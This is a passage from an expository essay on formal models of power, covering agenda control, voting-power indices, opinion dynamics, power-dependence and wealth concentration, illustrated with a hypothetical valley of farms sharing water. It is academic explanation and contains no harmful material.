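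That protection depends on A having to announce its agenda. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) studied a setter who chooses each proposal after seeing the result of the last vote. With the same preferences and the same default, A needs only three proposals to get the contract. A first proposes the canal. C and D realise that if they refuse, A can still get the dam with its two remaining proposals. Both prefer A's company to the dam, so they accept the canal, then let the dam replace it, and finally approve A's company. The farms foresee all of this and still end up with an option that each likes less than the default.

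Ali and colleagues prove that, given enough rounds, such a setter always gets its favourite option if and only if the problem is "manipulable". A problem is manipulable if, for every option except the setter's favourite, there is another that both the setter and a majority prefer. The August release is not manipulable, because no level is better than 5 for both A and a majority. But when options have three or more dimensions, the standard spatial model is almost always manipulable.

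Problems of dividing something up pass as well, and three rounds are then enough under majority rule. In the water example, A would take all 12 units even if the farms looked ahead:

1. With one proposal left, A has to give two farms the 4 units they already have. It keeps 4, and the third farm gets nothing.
2. With two left, the farm that expects to get nothing will agree to nothing, so A has to give 4 units to only one other farm and keeps 8.
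3. With three left, two farms expect nothing if they refuse, and A keeps everything.

As before, an indifferent farm votes yes, and A could add a few drops to make sure of it.

The result requires a deadline. If A could keep making proposals forever, the farms would have reason to refuse a small gain that A might take back later. Ali and colleagues point to earlier models of open-ended negotiation in which this greatly reduces the setter's power, and conclude that a setter without a natural deadline benefits from inventing one. The setter can also benefit from bundling a simple decision with other issues, even settled ones, because the extra dimensions make the problem manipulable.

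### Rules that limit the chair

Parliaments in the English-speaking world usually vote on the status quo last. The winning option must then be the status quo or beat it in a direct vote. If the ordinary road repair is the status quo, A can get the canal but not the dam or its own contract. Another remedy is to vote on one issue at a time. *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models* (Shepsle, 1979) considered this as a response to McKelvey. Separate votes on the release and on the dam budget would prevent the bundling that helps A.

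Even without such rules, some results are much harder to reach than others. Feld and colleagues measure this with the yolk, the smallest circle that touches every median line. Its centre marks the middle of the voters' wishes, and its radius *r* measures how far the voters are from having an unbeaten option. If *r* is zero, the chair cannot move the result away from the centre. Otherwise, one vote can move it at most 2*r* further out, and *k* votes at most 2*kr*. If the agenda is public and the voters look ahead, the limit is 4*r* however many votes there are. By contrast, the chair can reach any point closer to the centre than the default in at most two votes.

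A chair that wants an extreme result may therefore need a long series of votes that swing back and forth across the range of options. A rule against large changes makes this harder. In an example from Feld and colleagues, *r* is 1 and no proposal can be more than 6 units from the current option. One vote can then move the result another 2 units outward from 2 units out, but only about 0.6 from 10 units out and 0.2 from 30. Feld and colleagues expect the yolk to be small in most real groups, which would make McKelvey's theorem less alarming in practice. But Farm A does not need an extreme result if what it wants is already close to the centre.

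### Votes and voting power

A voter's share of the votes can also be a poor guide to its power. Miller mentions shareholder meetings, where votes depend on ownership, and international organisations that weight votes by financial contribution. Suppose the farms set up a water company in which A has 50 votes, B has 49 and C has 1, and a decision needs 51. A can pass a decision with either B or C, but B and C can't pass one without A, so B and C have equal power even though B has 49 times as many votes.

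In 1954 Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed a way to measure power in such a body. Imagine that the members join a coalition one at a time. The member whose votes bring the total up to the quota is pivotal, because its arrival turns a losing coalition into a winning one. A member's Shapley–Shubik index is the share of all possible orders in which it is pivotal. Three members can join in six orders:

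| Order of joining | Running total of votes | Pivotal member |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 50, 99, 100 | B |
| A, C, B | 50, 51, 100 | C |
| B, A, C | 49, 99, 100 | A |
| B, C, A | 49, 50, 100 | A |
| C, A, B | 1, 51, 100 | A |
| C, B, A | 1, 50, 100 | A |

A is pivotal in four of the six orders, so its index is 4/6, while B and C have 1/6 each. B's 49 votes give it no more power than C's single vote, because either can give A a majority, and together they cannot reach 51 without A.

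Small changes in votes can greatly change a member's power. If A gives one vote to C, the totals are 49, 49 and 2, any two members can pass a decision, and each has an index of 1/3. If A instead buys one vote from B, it has 51 votes, decides everything alone, and has an index of 1.

The index treats all orders as equally likely and ignores what the members want and who makes the proposals. It is zero for a chair without a vote, even when the chair can choose the winner. It measures only the power that comes from the voting rule, and A may also have power from other sources.

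### Decisions that nobody raises

If the default August release were 9, A would do best in the setter model by proposing nothing. All four small farms would prefer 6, but only A can call a vote, so the release would stay at 9. Political scientists call this a non-decision, and Bachrach and Baratz accused Dahl's school of missing this kind of power.

The minutes would look the same if every farm were happy with 9, or if the small farms wanted a change but thought it pointless to ask. Most proposals that are never made are ones nobody wanted, so a researcher who blames A for the absence of one needs separate evidence that the other farms would have supported it. Even the votes that take place show only part of what the voters want. A committee that chooses among four repairs in three votes compares only three of the six possible pairs, and Miller notes that such votes can never reveal a cycle.

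Researchers can detect a setter's power without a record of the proposals it held back by comparing groups that have different defaults. Romer and Rosenthal proposed to do this with school districts in Oregon, where the board needed voters' approval to spend more than a legal limit. The limit grew by 6 percent a year from a base that depended on what the district had spent in 1916, so the current school officials could not have chosen it. If the officials had no power over the agenda, the limit should make no difference to the budgets that voters approve. If they did, districts with a low limit should spend more than otherwise similar districts with a higher one.

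A more direct test would be to let any farm put a proposal to the vote. If a release of 6 then passes at the next meeting, A had gained 3 units by controlling the agenda. If nobody proposes a change, the farms may be content with 9, afraid of A, or convinced by its forecast of a dry August.

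## Models of ideological power: whose beliefs the group adopts

If the small farms believe A's forecast of a dry August, they will ask for the late release themselves, and A won't need to threaten them or hold the chair. Proskurnikov and Tempo (2017), in *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I*, trace the standard model of how one member's belief spreads through a group to the social psychologist John French. In the 1950s he looked for a way to measure "social power", an individual's ability to control what the group ends up thinking. In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed a more general version, which experts could use to merge their probability estimates.

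### Repeated averaging

In DeGroot's model, each agent starts with a numerical belief and divides a total weight of 1 among the agents it trusts, which may include itself. In every round, it replaces its belief with the weighted average of those agents' beliefs.

Suppose the farms want to know how many weeks of the summer will be dry. A starts at 10 and the four small farms all start at 4. Because the small farms begin alike and update alike, we can treat them as one party. The weights make up the trust matrix:

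| | Weight on A's belief | Weight on the small farms' belief |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Small farms | 0.5 | 0.5 |

After one round A believes 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4, and the small farms believe 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7. The next rounds use these new numbers:

| Round | A | Small farms |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 4 |
| 1 | 9.4 | 7 |
| 2 | 9.16 | 8.2 |
| 3 | 9.06 | 8.68 |
| Eventually | 9 | 9 |

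A has moved by one week and the small farms by five.

### Influence weights

An agent's influence weight is the share of the group's final belief that traces back to that agent's starting belief. Call the weights *s*<sub>A</sub> and *s*<sub>S</sub>. The farms would end up in the same place if we started counting one round later, so the weights must give the same answer for the beliefs after round 1 as for the starting beliefs. A's starting belief enters round 1 twice, with a weight of 0.9 in A's new belief and 0.5 in the small farms' new belief. Therefore

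*s*<sub>A</sub> = 0.9 *s*<sub>A</sub> + 0.5 *s*<sub>S</sub>.

Since the two weights add up to 1, *s*<sub>A</sub> is 5/6 and *s*<sub>S</sub> is 1/6, and the final belief is 5/6 × 10 + 1/6 × 4 = 9 weeks. For a larger group, the same condition is *s* = *sT*, where *T* is the trust matrix and *s* is the row of influence weights, so an agent is influential if influential agents trust it. If all five farms had equal influence, the group would have settled at 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.2 weeks, so A's extra influence adds 3.8 dry weeks to the forecast.

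Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, give a general formula for a group with this structure. If each small farm puts a weight of *a* on A, and A puts a total weight of *b* on the small farms, A's influence weight is *a*/(*a* + *b*). This does not depend on the number of small farms, so with a thousand of them A would still have 5/6 of the influence, and they would share the remaining sixth. A can also have a large influence when the small farms don't trust it very much. If they cut their weight on A from 0.5 to 0.1, A still has half the influence, because the total weight it puts on them is also 0.1.

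A doesn't need a large audience to have a lot of influence. In another of Golub and Jackson's examples, the agents stand in a line and each listens mainly to the one in front. Suppose each puts a weight of 0.9 on the agent in front and 0.1 on the agent behind, while A, at the head of the line, puts 0.9 on itself. Only one agent listens to A directly, but A's influence weight is about 89 percent.

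Part of A's influence comes from repetition. By round 1 the small farms have given A's forecast the same weight as their own, which brings them to 7. A then announces 9.4, which they could have worked out from the two original forecasts. A careful farmer would therefore learn nothing from it and stay at 7, but DeGroot's farmers treat it as new information and gradually move to 9. Only experiments can show whether real people update this way and defer so much to a central member.

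More careful agents would give more weight to neighbours with better information. In *Learning from Neighbors about a Changing State*, Dasaratha, Golub and Hak (2018) find that an agent's influence then depends much more on how good its information is than on how many neighbours it has. This would not help the small farms if A owned the only weather station, because A would also have the best information.

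### Members who do not update

A can gain influence simply by never updating. It then puts a weight of 1 on itself, so *b* is zero and A's influence weight is 1. The small farms move from 4 to 7, then 8.5, then 9.25, and converge to 10. They would converge to 10 even if they put a weight of only 0.01 on A, but far more slowly.

A second stubborn agent offsets this. Proskurnikov and Tempo describe an agent that divides its trust equally among itself and two others who never change their minds, and ends up halfway between those two. If a rival weather service always predicted 4 dry weeks and the small farms trusted it as much as they trusted A, they would settle at 7 weeks. *Friedkin–Johnsen Social Influence Dynamics on Networks* (Boudourides, 2026) treats stubborn agents as the boundary of a network and persuadable ones as its interior. The persuadable agents' opinions can then be calculated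 from those of the stubborn agents, much as a physicist works out the temperature inside a metal plate from the temperature at its edges.

Most people are only partly stubborn. In the model that Friedkin and Johnsen (1990), in *Social influence and opinions*, proposed, an agent's starting belief comes from its own circumstances, and these continue to affect it. A farm with its own rain gauge, for example, keeps seeing the readings whatever its neighbours say. In each round,

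new belief = *α* × (weighted average of the beliefs the agent trusts) + (1 − *α*) × (its starting belief).

When *α* is 1, this is DeGroot's model. When *α* is lower, the farms never fully agree. With the same trust matrix as before, they settle at these forecasts:

| Openness (*α*) | A | Small farms | A's share in the small farms' final belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 83% |
| 0.8 | 9.3 | 7.5 | 59% |
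| 0.5 | 9.6 | 5.9 | 31% |
| 0 | 10.0 | 4.0 | 0% |

A modest attachment to their own evidence therefore protects the small farms a good deal, even though A is equally attached to its own. This attachment also leaves a disagreement that an outsider can see. Friedkin and Johnsen used the model to argue that sociologists did not need separate theories of conformity and lasting conflict, since the same process can produce either.

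### When a large group finds the truth

A may know more about the weather, in which case its neighbours do well to follow it. Golub and Jackson study groups of DeGroot's agents in which nobody starts out especially well informed. Each agent's starting belief is the truth plus an independent error that is zero on average. They prove that the group's final belief approaches the truth as the group grows if and only if the largest influence weight shrinks toward zero.

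Suppose a typical farm's forecast is wrong by 3 weeks. With 900 equally influential farms, most of the errors cancel out and the group is typically wrong by 0.1 weeks. If A keeps an influence weight of 5/6, the group is typically wrong by at least 2.5 weeks, however many farms join.

The condition is easiest to check when all listening is mutual and each agent gives the same weight to everyone it hears. An agent's influence is then proportional to its number of contacts, so only a member with a large share of all the contacts can mislead the group. In other networks, a small group can mislead the rest if everyone else pays it some attention, even indirectly. Rapid agreement doesn't show that a group is accurate. If everyone listens only to A, they all adopt A's initial belief after one round, whether or not it is correct.

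The theorem also assumes that everyone starts with some information. *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (2016) drops that assumption and finds that the final belief may reflect only a fraction of what the group knows, even in networks that meet Golub and Jackson's condition. If only A and one small farm have a view about August, each one's influence depends on how many of the others are closer to it in the network.

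Golub and Jackson's condition concerns error, not drift toward A's goals. An honest A with too much influence will mislead its neighbours toward a wet August as often as toward a dry one. But if A exaggerates because it wants the water held back, the error is in the same direction every year. With an influence weight of 5/6, an exaggeration of six weeks adds five weeks to the group's forecast, however many neighbours A has.

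The small farms could trust A less each time it is wrong. The model leaves this out because its weights never change, a rigidity Golub and Jackson acknowledge. The farms would have to cut their weight on A from 0.5 to 0.02 to bring A's influence down to 1/6. They can check a rainfall forecast against the rain, but claims about what is good for them are much harder to check.

### Facts, means and goals

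The number that the agents average can represent almost anything. Friedkin and Johnsen apply their model to preferences, expectations, beliefs and sentiments alike, and Golub and Jackson note that their "beliefs" could also be behaviour that people adjust to match their neighbours'. But A's influence might change three quite different things:

- **What the small farms believe about the facts.** They come to expect nine dry weeks, but still want a good income from early vegetables.
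- **What they believe serves their goals.** They expect a normal summer, but A convinces them that late crops would earn them more.
- **Their goals.** They come to value being late growers like A, and want the water held back even if it costs them money.

A farm that is wrong about the weather or the price of late crops may find out from a rain gauge or a season's accounts, and will then object. If its goals have changed instead, no measurement could show that it has made a mistake.

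Changed goals also make drift hard to see. With A's weight at 0.6, the June release was 44 percent, 24 points below the equal-weight result of 68. Suppose the small farms, which wanted 80 percent then, now want 30, while A still wants 20. The release falls to 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 30 = 24 percent, while equal weights would give 28. The drift is 4 points when measured against what the farms now want, but 44 points when measured against what they used to want.

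The remedies for coercion and agenda control don't work here. Even if the small farms put their own locks on the sluices, let any member make proposals and gave each farm one vote, they would still choose to release 30 percent.

But people also change their goals for ordinary reasons. The small farmers may have tried growing late crops and enjoyed it, or A may have given them good arguments. If every change that suited A counted as drift, A could never legitimately persuade anybody. To tell drift from legitimate change, an observer needs a standard other than what the small farmers now say they want.

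### Real interests

Lukes defines power by people's real interests, so someone can be subject to power while perfectly content. *Social theory and the problem of power pt 4* (Social Theory Applied, 2013) quotes his definition, on which A has exercised power over B if A affects B in a way that goes against B's interests.

Lukes (2005) recounts in *Power* that when critics pressed Bachrach and Baratz on how anyone could detect a hidden conflict, the two conceded that a researcher who finds no conflict, open or covert, must assume that the consensus is genuine. Lukes replied that power may itself have produced the consensus.

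Lukes's answer means that if power has shaped what people want, somebody has to say what they would want without it, because those are their real interests. Social Theory Applied, in *Social theory and the problem of power part 5* (2013), reports this reliance on hypothetical desires as one of the main criticisms of Lukes. An analyst who is sure that the small farms ought to grow vegetables can dismiss any objection from the farmers as A's influence, and the farmers cannot prove the analyst wrong. Even easy cases involve a judgement. Lukes thought it obvious that informed citizens would rather not be poisoned by air pollution, provided that cleaner air did not mean more unemployment.

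Evidence can leave less to the analyst's judgment. We can ask what the small farms wanted before A began to forecast, what similar farms want in a valley with no equivalent of A, and whether the farmers change their minds after hearing from someone else. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the other valley may have different soil and some previous influence may have shaped what the farmers wanted earlier. But an analyst who has no such evidence is only stating their own preference about what the farms should grow.

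### Why the losers may stay quiet

Ideological power is only one explanation for a lack of protest. The sociologist Charles Tilly asked why subordinate groups comply if domination so consistently hurts them. His possible answers include hidden rebellion, benefits in return, the pursuit of other goals such as esteem, ignorance of their true interests, force, inertia, and what they would lose by resisting. Lukes agrees that all of these may be at work. The small farms might draw extra water at night, value the use of A's pump, enjoy A's good opinion, believe its forecast, or fear for their sluices.

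The anthropologist James Scott studied slavery, serfdom, caste and prisons, and concluded that people under domination pretend to consent in public and express their dissent in private, often in religious and ritual life. If the same is true in the valley, the small farms' goals have never changed and they consent only out of fear, so A's power is coercive. Lukes agrees that Scott has identified something important but thinks it is very unlikely to be the whole story.

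The political scientist Adam Przeworski argued that a few people can be mistaken about their interests, but mass delusion cannot last, because an ideology has to address people's interests to guide their daily lives. Workers consent to capitalism as long as they can act as if it allows them to improve their material conditions, and beyond certain limits they withdraw their consent. Lukes considers this a major part of the explanation for why capitalism, like every other economic system, persists.

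The opinion models suggest when Przeworski's claim about delusion is likely to hold. In DeGroot's model, a whole society can remain wrong indefinitely if one source has enough influence. In Friedkin and Johnsen's model, people's own circumstances continually counteract that influence. Workers can see their own wages, so a delusion about wages should be hard to maintain. They have much less independent evidence about how they would fare under an economic system they have never lived in.

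People may also adjust their wishes to what seems possible, even if no one persuades them to. The social theorist Jon Elster called these adjusted wishes adaptive preferences. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum described women in India who depended heavily on men, had few opportunities and often suffered violence at home, but regarded their situation as normal and didn't feel wronged. Similarly, a small farm that has never received June water may stop wanting it. A has then changed what the farm wants by limiting its options.

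These explanations predict different reactions to a change in the farms' situation. If the small farms choose an 80 percent release as soon as they can vote in secret, they were pretending. If they change their minds after an independent forecast, A had misled them about the weather. If they return to early vegetables a few years after getting their own pump, they had probably adapted to what A's position allowed. If they still want the late release after all this, either A has changed their goals or they have come to prefer late crops for their own reasons. Only the history of how they came to want it can help decide which.

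## Models of structural power: who depends on whom

If the small farms plant late because they need a pump and only A has one, their need alone gives A power over them. A does not have to threaten them, keep anything off the agenda or mislead them about the weather. The sociologist Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, built a theory of power on needs of this kind.

### Power as the other side's dependence

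Emerson objected to studies that ranked the members of a community from most to least powerful. Someone may dominate one neighbour and defer to another, so he treated power as a property of the relation between two parties. A's power over B is the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, and it equals B's dependence on A:

*P*<sub>AB</sub> = *D*<sub>BA</sub>.

B's dependence on A rises with how much B wants what A supplies and falls with how easily B can get it elsewhere. The cost of the alternatives also matters. B still depends on A's pump, even with a river two miles away, if carrying the water costs more than the crop is worth. Emerson left the exact formula to be worked out by observation, so his rule covers what raises or lowers A's power but not by how much.

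Dependence usually runs both ways. If A needs B's help at harvest, B has some power over A, and A's power advantage is its power over B minus B's power over A. In Emerson's view, equal powers don't cancel out, because two farms that cannot do without each other can each strongly influence the other. A's advantage can grow when B's well runs dry and B depends more on A, or when A buys a harvester and no longer needs B's help. Some arguments about advanced AI extend this last possibility to human labour in general.

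### One pump and two farms

Emerson's theory doesn't include payoffs, but adding them to a small example shows how large an advantage can become. Suppose two small farms, B1 and B2, both want to use A's pump, which can serve only one of them each week. Serving either farm raises its harvest by 10 units, and A and that farm split the gain however they agree. The other farm gains nothing that week, and B1 and B2 have nothing to trade with each other.

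If B1 were the only customer, neither side would have an alternative, and Nash's formula would give each of them 5 units. But B2 is also a customer and would get nothing from that deal, so it offers A 6 units and keeps 4. B1 would then go a week without water, so it offers 7. The bidding stops when A gets 9, because a farm that offered 10 would gain nothing. If the farms can bid in fractions of a unit, A's share gets even closer to 10.

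Nash's formula leads to the same place. A's disagreement point with B1 is whatever A could get from B2, and since the two farms are alike, A should get the same share, *x*, from either. Therefore

*x* = (10 + *x* − 0)/2,

and the only solution is *x* = 10.

A only has to accept the better of two offers. It has not threatened anyone, and it may not even know why the offers are so good. Emerson describes two children who play together as equals until a third moves into the neighbourhood and meets only one of them. He predicts that the child with two playmates will slowly come to dominate the child with one, even if none of the three understands what is happening.

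A gets nearly everything in the original example because one farm always has to go without, not because A has two partners. If the pump could serve both farms every week, B1 would lose nothing when A dealt with B2, and neither farm would need to outbid the other. A would split 10 units equally with each of them.

### Adding a link

Now suppose a new road lets B1 and B2 share tools and labour, which also yields 10 units. Each farm still has time for only one partner a week. All three farms are in the same position, since each can turn to either of the others. Both sides of any bargain have the same alternative, so the formula gives *x* = (10 + *x* − *x*)/2 = 5.

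One farm still misses out each week, and it can always tempt one of the others away with a better offer, so no agreement is completely stable. But A no longer has an advantage. If each farm misses out a third of the time, each averages 3.3 units a week.

A less valuable link between B1 and B2 would help them less. If they could produce only 4 extra units together, they would get 2 each, and neither would have much reason to accept less than 2 from A, so A's share would fall only to about 8.

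Emerson distinguishes this remedy from a coalition. The road gives each small farm an alternative to A, whereas in a coalition the two farms deal with A as a single party. With one party on each side, A gets 5 units and the small farms share the other 5:

| Arrangement | A's weekly average | Each small farm's weekly average |
|---|---|---|
| A serves one of two unlinked farms | Nearly 10 | Nearly 0 |
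| A serves both farms every week | 10 | 5 |
| B1 and B2 can also work together | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| B1 and B2 bargain as one | 5 | 2.5 |

The coalition is also more fragile, because nothing about the road stops a small farm from making its own deal with A. B2 could secretly offer A 6 units and keep 4, which is more than the 2.5 it gets from the coalition.

Emerson lists two other ways to reduce an imbalance. The small farms could want less of what A supplies, for example by growing crops that need no pumped water. Or they could give A something it values, such as status in the growers' association, so that A has more to lose if they leave. He distinguishes these from what he calls cost reduction, in which the weaker party changes its values so that meeting the other's demands hurts less. A small farm that learns to like late crops still needs the pump as much as before and remains exposed to A's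 next demand.

Emerson expected unbalanced relations to be unstable, because a party that uses its advantage gives the others a reason to look for alternatives or join forces. If a town has only one source of housing loans, for example, its home builders will welcome a second lender. This tendency works against drift, but A has reasons to resist it. In the farm example, with the road, A loses about 6.7 units a week and each small farm gains about 3.3. A would therefore pay as much to block the road as both small farms together would pay to build it, and A doesn't have to agree with anyone on how to split the bill. Emerson thought that predicting which remedy will occur, if any, requires studying the particular case.

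### Anticipation

B1 and B2 at least make offers, which an observer could record. Emerson noted that A's power becomes visible only when A demands something B would resist. But if B knows how much it needs A, it may adjust before A demands anything.

The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in "The Market as Prison" (1982) that democratic governments are in this position toward business. *Lindblom on The Market As Prison* (Farrelly, 2007) summarises his argument that a government in a market economy cannot compel people to invest or hire, so it has to induce them. Many reforms would weaken those inducements and automatically bring unemployment or a sluggish economy. Farrelly gives the example of doubling the minimum wage overnight. Some voters might like the idea, but he argues that no party would do it because mass unemployment and capital flight would outweigh the benefits.

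Farrelly calls these effects punishments, but nobody has to intend them as punishment. A firm that cancels a factory because higher wages would make it unprofitable is responding as it would to a rise in the price of steel. If its managers tell the government they will cancel the factory unless it drops the reform, they are making a threat, and their power is at least partly coercive. Lindblom's argument requires only that the firm would cancel the factory and that the government can foresee this.

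Business depends on government as well. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, Lindblom's 1977 book holds that markets exist only under the protection of political authority. In Emerson's terms, business has an advantage where it has better alternatives. A company can often invest in another country, while a government can't easily replace its economy. Farrelly similarly argues that philosophers who work out what justice requires in a closed society, which industry cannot leave, underestimate what a real government must offer to keep industry from leaving.

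Blokland's *Politics is no Match for Business* uses Elon Musk's dealings with the social democratic government of Brandenburg, the German state where Tesla opened a factory, to illustrate what Lindblom called the "privileged position of business". Such a case can show a government accommodating a company, but the same behaviour could also result from lobbying, a threat to build elsewhere, or the government wanting the factory anyway.

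### Taxes in force and taxes expected

Przeworski and Wallerstein (1988), in *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital*, used a formal model to examine a strong version of this argument. It holds that the capitalist system itself forces every government to protect the essential claims of those who own productive wealth, no matter who wins elections. They conclude that this is false once a suitable set of taxes and transfers is in place. Almost any division of consumption between wage earners and owners is then compatible with continued private investment.

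A simple tax shows how this is possible. Suppose A has 100 units of money, which it can spend on itself now or invest and turn into 120 next year. The valley council takes half of whatever A spends on itself but doesn't tax the money A invests. A keeps 50 if it spends the money now, and 60 if it invests the money and spends the proceeds next year. Waiting still brings A 20 percent more, as it would without a tax, even though the council takes half of A's consumption.

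The result changes if A expects the tax to start next year:

| | A keeps if it spends now | A keeps if it invests and spends next year | Return on investing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tax in either year | 100 | 120 | +20% |
| Tax in both years | 50 | 60 | +20% |
| Tax expected next year | 100 | 60 | −40% |

A will now spend its money this year, before the tax begins. Przeworski and Wallerstein find the same pattern in their model, where owners invest less while they expect a policy that redistributes income, even if the policy does not reduce investment once it is in force.

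Democracies usually give owners time to anticipate a new tax. Parties campaign on it, win an election and then debate the details, and investment may fall throughout. Voters can therefore experience the slump before they receive any benefit, and may vote the government out in the meantime. A government could impose the tax overnight, but owners might then fear another surprise tax.

If Przeworski and Wallerstein are right, a government that gets through the transition has much more freedom than Lindblom's image of a prison suggests. Lukes and Haglund's comparison with Scandinavia, which is capitalist but distributes income differently, fits this conclusion. But a formal model can only show what is possible, not how tightly owners constrain actual governments. The valley example also assumes that A can't avoid the tax by moving its money elsewhere.

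### Can a structure hold power?

A clearly has the advantage in the pump example because it owns the pump. It's harder to say who has power when many people share the strong position. Suppose a thousand small investors each withdraw a little money after a reform, and the government then repeals the reform. By Dahl's measure, each investor has close to zero power over the government, because the government would have repealed the reform even if that investor had stayed.

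In *Automatic Authorities*, the philosopher Lazar (2024) treats power as a relation between agents. He describes social structures as networks of elements such as roles, incentives and norms, which different people can occupy or follow at different times. These structures often determine who has power over whom, but "all power is ultimately exercised by agents". In his example, the American legal and criminal justice systems, including the police, give White people power over Black people.

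Lazar accepts that structures can affect people in ways we would call power if one person had chosen those effects. He still reserves the word "power" for agents, because we have other concepts for how structures distribute opportunities but no other for the relation between an agent and those it has power over. He adopts this usage for his own purposes and doesn't claim to settle the dispute.

The opposing view, which Lazar associates with the philosopher Sally Haslanger among others, is that structures themselves can have power over people. The repealed reform seems to support this view, since no investor decided the result. But Lazar also thinks an unorganised set of people, which he calls an aggregate, can hold power, so he could say that the investors held power collectively. It is unclear whether they pass his rough test for having power, which includes the ability to do otherwise.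 Each investor could have left their money in the country, but would have been worse off without changing the result, and they had no means of deciding together.

Two people could therefore agree on every fact about the repeal and still disagree about whether the investors or the market had power over the government. Which view we take matters more when we assign responsibility. We can ask an agent to act differently and blame it if it refuses. But structures usually arise from the uncoordinated choices of many people. Those people may need to coordinate to change a structure, and it's hard to say which of them should begin.

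### Intermediaries that are both structure and agent

*Governing the Algorithmic City* (Lazar, 2024) applies a similar distinction to algorithmic intermediaries, which are computer systems that connect people and shape their dealings, such as search engines, social media, online marketplaces and AI chatbots. Human intermediaries, such as brokers and matchmakers, have always had what Lazar calls agential intermediary power. They learn what each side wants and adapt to it, usually for their own profit, but can handle only so many clients.

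Laws, social norms and languages also shape how people deal with one another, an influence Lazar calls structural intermediary power. They reach whole populations, but no one can change them at will, and they can't adapt to each person. Lazar argues that algorithmic intermediaries combine that reach with an agent's ability to adapt. A change to Google's search algorithm can alter economic opportunities across whole communities, and Mark Zuckerberg could decide to change what billions of Facebook users see.

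In the pump example, A benefited from the missing link between B1 and B2 but had not caused it. If the small farms could find partners only through an online exchange that A ran, A could hide their offers from each other. A would then be choosing the network's links as well as profiting from its position in the network. The small farms might not notice, since each would see only that it had no offers from its neighbour.

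Lazar supports his conceptual argument with examples but does not measure how much control the owners of these systems have. He warns that their social effects are often unintended, because users resist the systems or put them to other uses. The most advanced AI systems also make some decisions that their designers cannot foresee or control, and in those cases he thinks the system itself exercises power. But where a company can change the system, Lazar sees an advantage over older structures, because we know whom to hold responsible and what they could change.

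### Drift without intent

The argument for drift assumes that powerful agents use their power for their own goals. Agents with structural power can do this just by pursuing those goals while others adapt to them.

Suppose all five farms still have equal weight in deciding the June release. Each small farm prefers early vegetables and wants to release 80 percent, as long as it has its own well to water them. A runs its pump only in August. When a small farm's well silts up, it has to rely on the pump, so it plants late and asks for a 20 percent release, as A does. Each failed well then lowers the average by 12 points:

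| Small farms that depend on A's pump | June release |
|---|---|
| 0 | 68% |
| 1 | 56% |
| 2 | 44% |
| 3 | 32% |
| 4 | 20% |

After the fourth well fails, A gets exactly what it wants, although it has no extra votes and has done nothing new. It may not know that its neighbours would rather grow vegetables. They still have the same goals, but they can now achieve less without A.

A's goals still matter, though. If A cared about its neighbours' crops and knew what they wanted, it could run the pump for them in June.

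A second pump would help the small farms, because they could then plant early and the release would return to 68 percent. Banning threats, letting any farm make proposals, or providing an independent weather forecast would not help them. A researcher who suspects this kind of drift should therefore record what alternatives the weaker farms have each year, as well as what A does.

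## Models of whether unequal power grows, persists or is checked

If A's extra weight lowers the June release from 68 percent to 44, and the release then stays at 44 for twenty years, the system is biased toward A but has stopped drifting. It drifts further only if A's power keeps growing. That growth can have an outside cause, as when the small farms' wells silted up one after another, or it can come from A's existing advantage, when A uses what it won last year to win more this year.

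### When an advantage compounds

Suppose A has 60 units of resources and the four small farms, acting as one party S, have 40. Each year the valley produces a surplus of 10 units, and A and S divide it by the contest function, with shares of the surplus in place of chances of winning. Neither side uses up its resources in the contest, and each adds its share of the surplus to what it already has. The results depend on the decisiveness parameter *k*:

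| Decisiveness | A's share of the first surplus | A's share of all resources after 1 year | After 10 years | After 90 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 0.5 | 55% | 59.6% | 57% | 53% |
| *k* = 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| *k* = 2 | 69% | 60.8% | 68% | 89% |

When *k* = 1, A gets 60 percent of each surplus, so its share of the resources stays at 60 percent. When *k* = 2, it gets more than 60 percent of the surplus, so its share is slightly larger the next year. When *k* = 0.5, it still gets more of each surplus than S does, but less than 60 percent, so its share falls.

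If A's weight in the June decision always equals its share of the resources, the release stays at 44 percent when *k* = 1, falls to about 27 percent after 90 years when *k* = 2, and rises to about 48 percent when *k* = 0.5. The release drifts toward A's goal only when *k* = 2. Even then, the small farms' resources grow from 40 units to about 111, although the farms lose most of their say over the water.

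These numbers are hypothetical. The growth is slow because the surplus stays at 10 units while the total rises. If the surplus were always a tenth of the total, A would reach 89 percent in about 25 years.

### Fair trades that end with one owner

Wealth can also become concentrated when the rules favour nobody. In the yard-sale model, which the physicist Anirban Chakraborti proposed in 2002, agents trade in random pairs. One of them pays too much or too little by mistake, so some wealth changes hands. The amount is a fraction of the poorer agent's wealth, and both agents are equally likely to gain.

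Suppose S has 40 units, A has 60, and each trade moves a quarter of the poorer party's wealth. Two trades have four equally likely results:

| First trade | Second trade | S ends with |
|---|---|---|
| S wins | S wins | 62.5 |
| S wins | S loses | 37.5 |
| S loses | S wins | 37.5 |
| S loses | S loses | 22.5 |

S still has 40 units on average, but it ends up with less than 40 in three cases out of four. After a loss it has less to stake, so a win of the same proportion doesn't recover the full loss. *On the Statistical Physics of Wealth Distribution* (2025) describes the process as a random walk whose steps shrink as either agent approaches zero, so the poorer an agent becomes, the harder it is for it to recover.

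In *A new probabilistic analysis of the yard-sale model*, Börgers and Greengard (2023) prove that one agent almost surely ends up with everything. They measure concentration by adding up the squares of the agents' shares, as antitrust authorities do with firms' market shares. With shares of 0.6 and 0.4, the sum is 0.52. If 0.1 changes hands, the sum becomes 0.50 or 0.58, averaging 0.54. Every trade raises the expected sum by at least twice the square of the amount traded, but the sum can never exceed 1. The amounts must therefore shrink toward zero, which happens only as one agent comes to hold nearly everything.

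Either agent can end up with all the wealth. A fair coin leaves each agent's average wealth unchanged, so each agent's chance of ending up with everything equals its starting share, which is 40 percent for S and 60 percent for A. Trading more cautiously doesn't change these odds. If the coin favours the richer agent, one agent still ends up with everything, but the odds no longer equal the starting shares.

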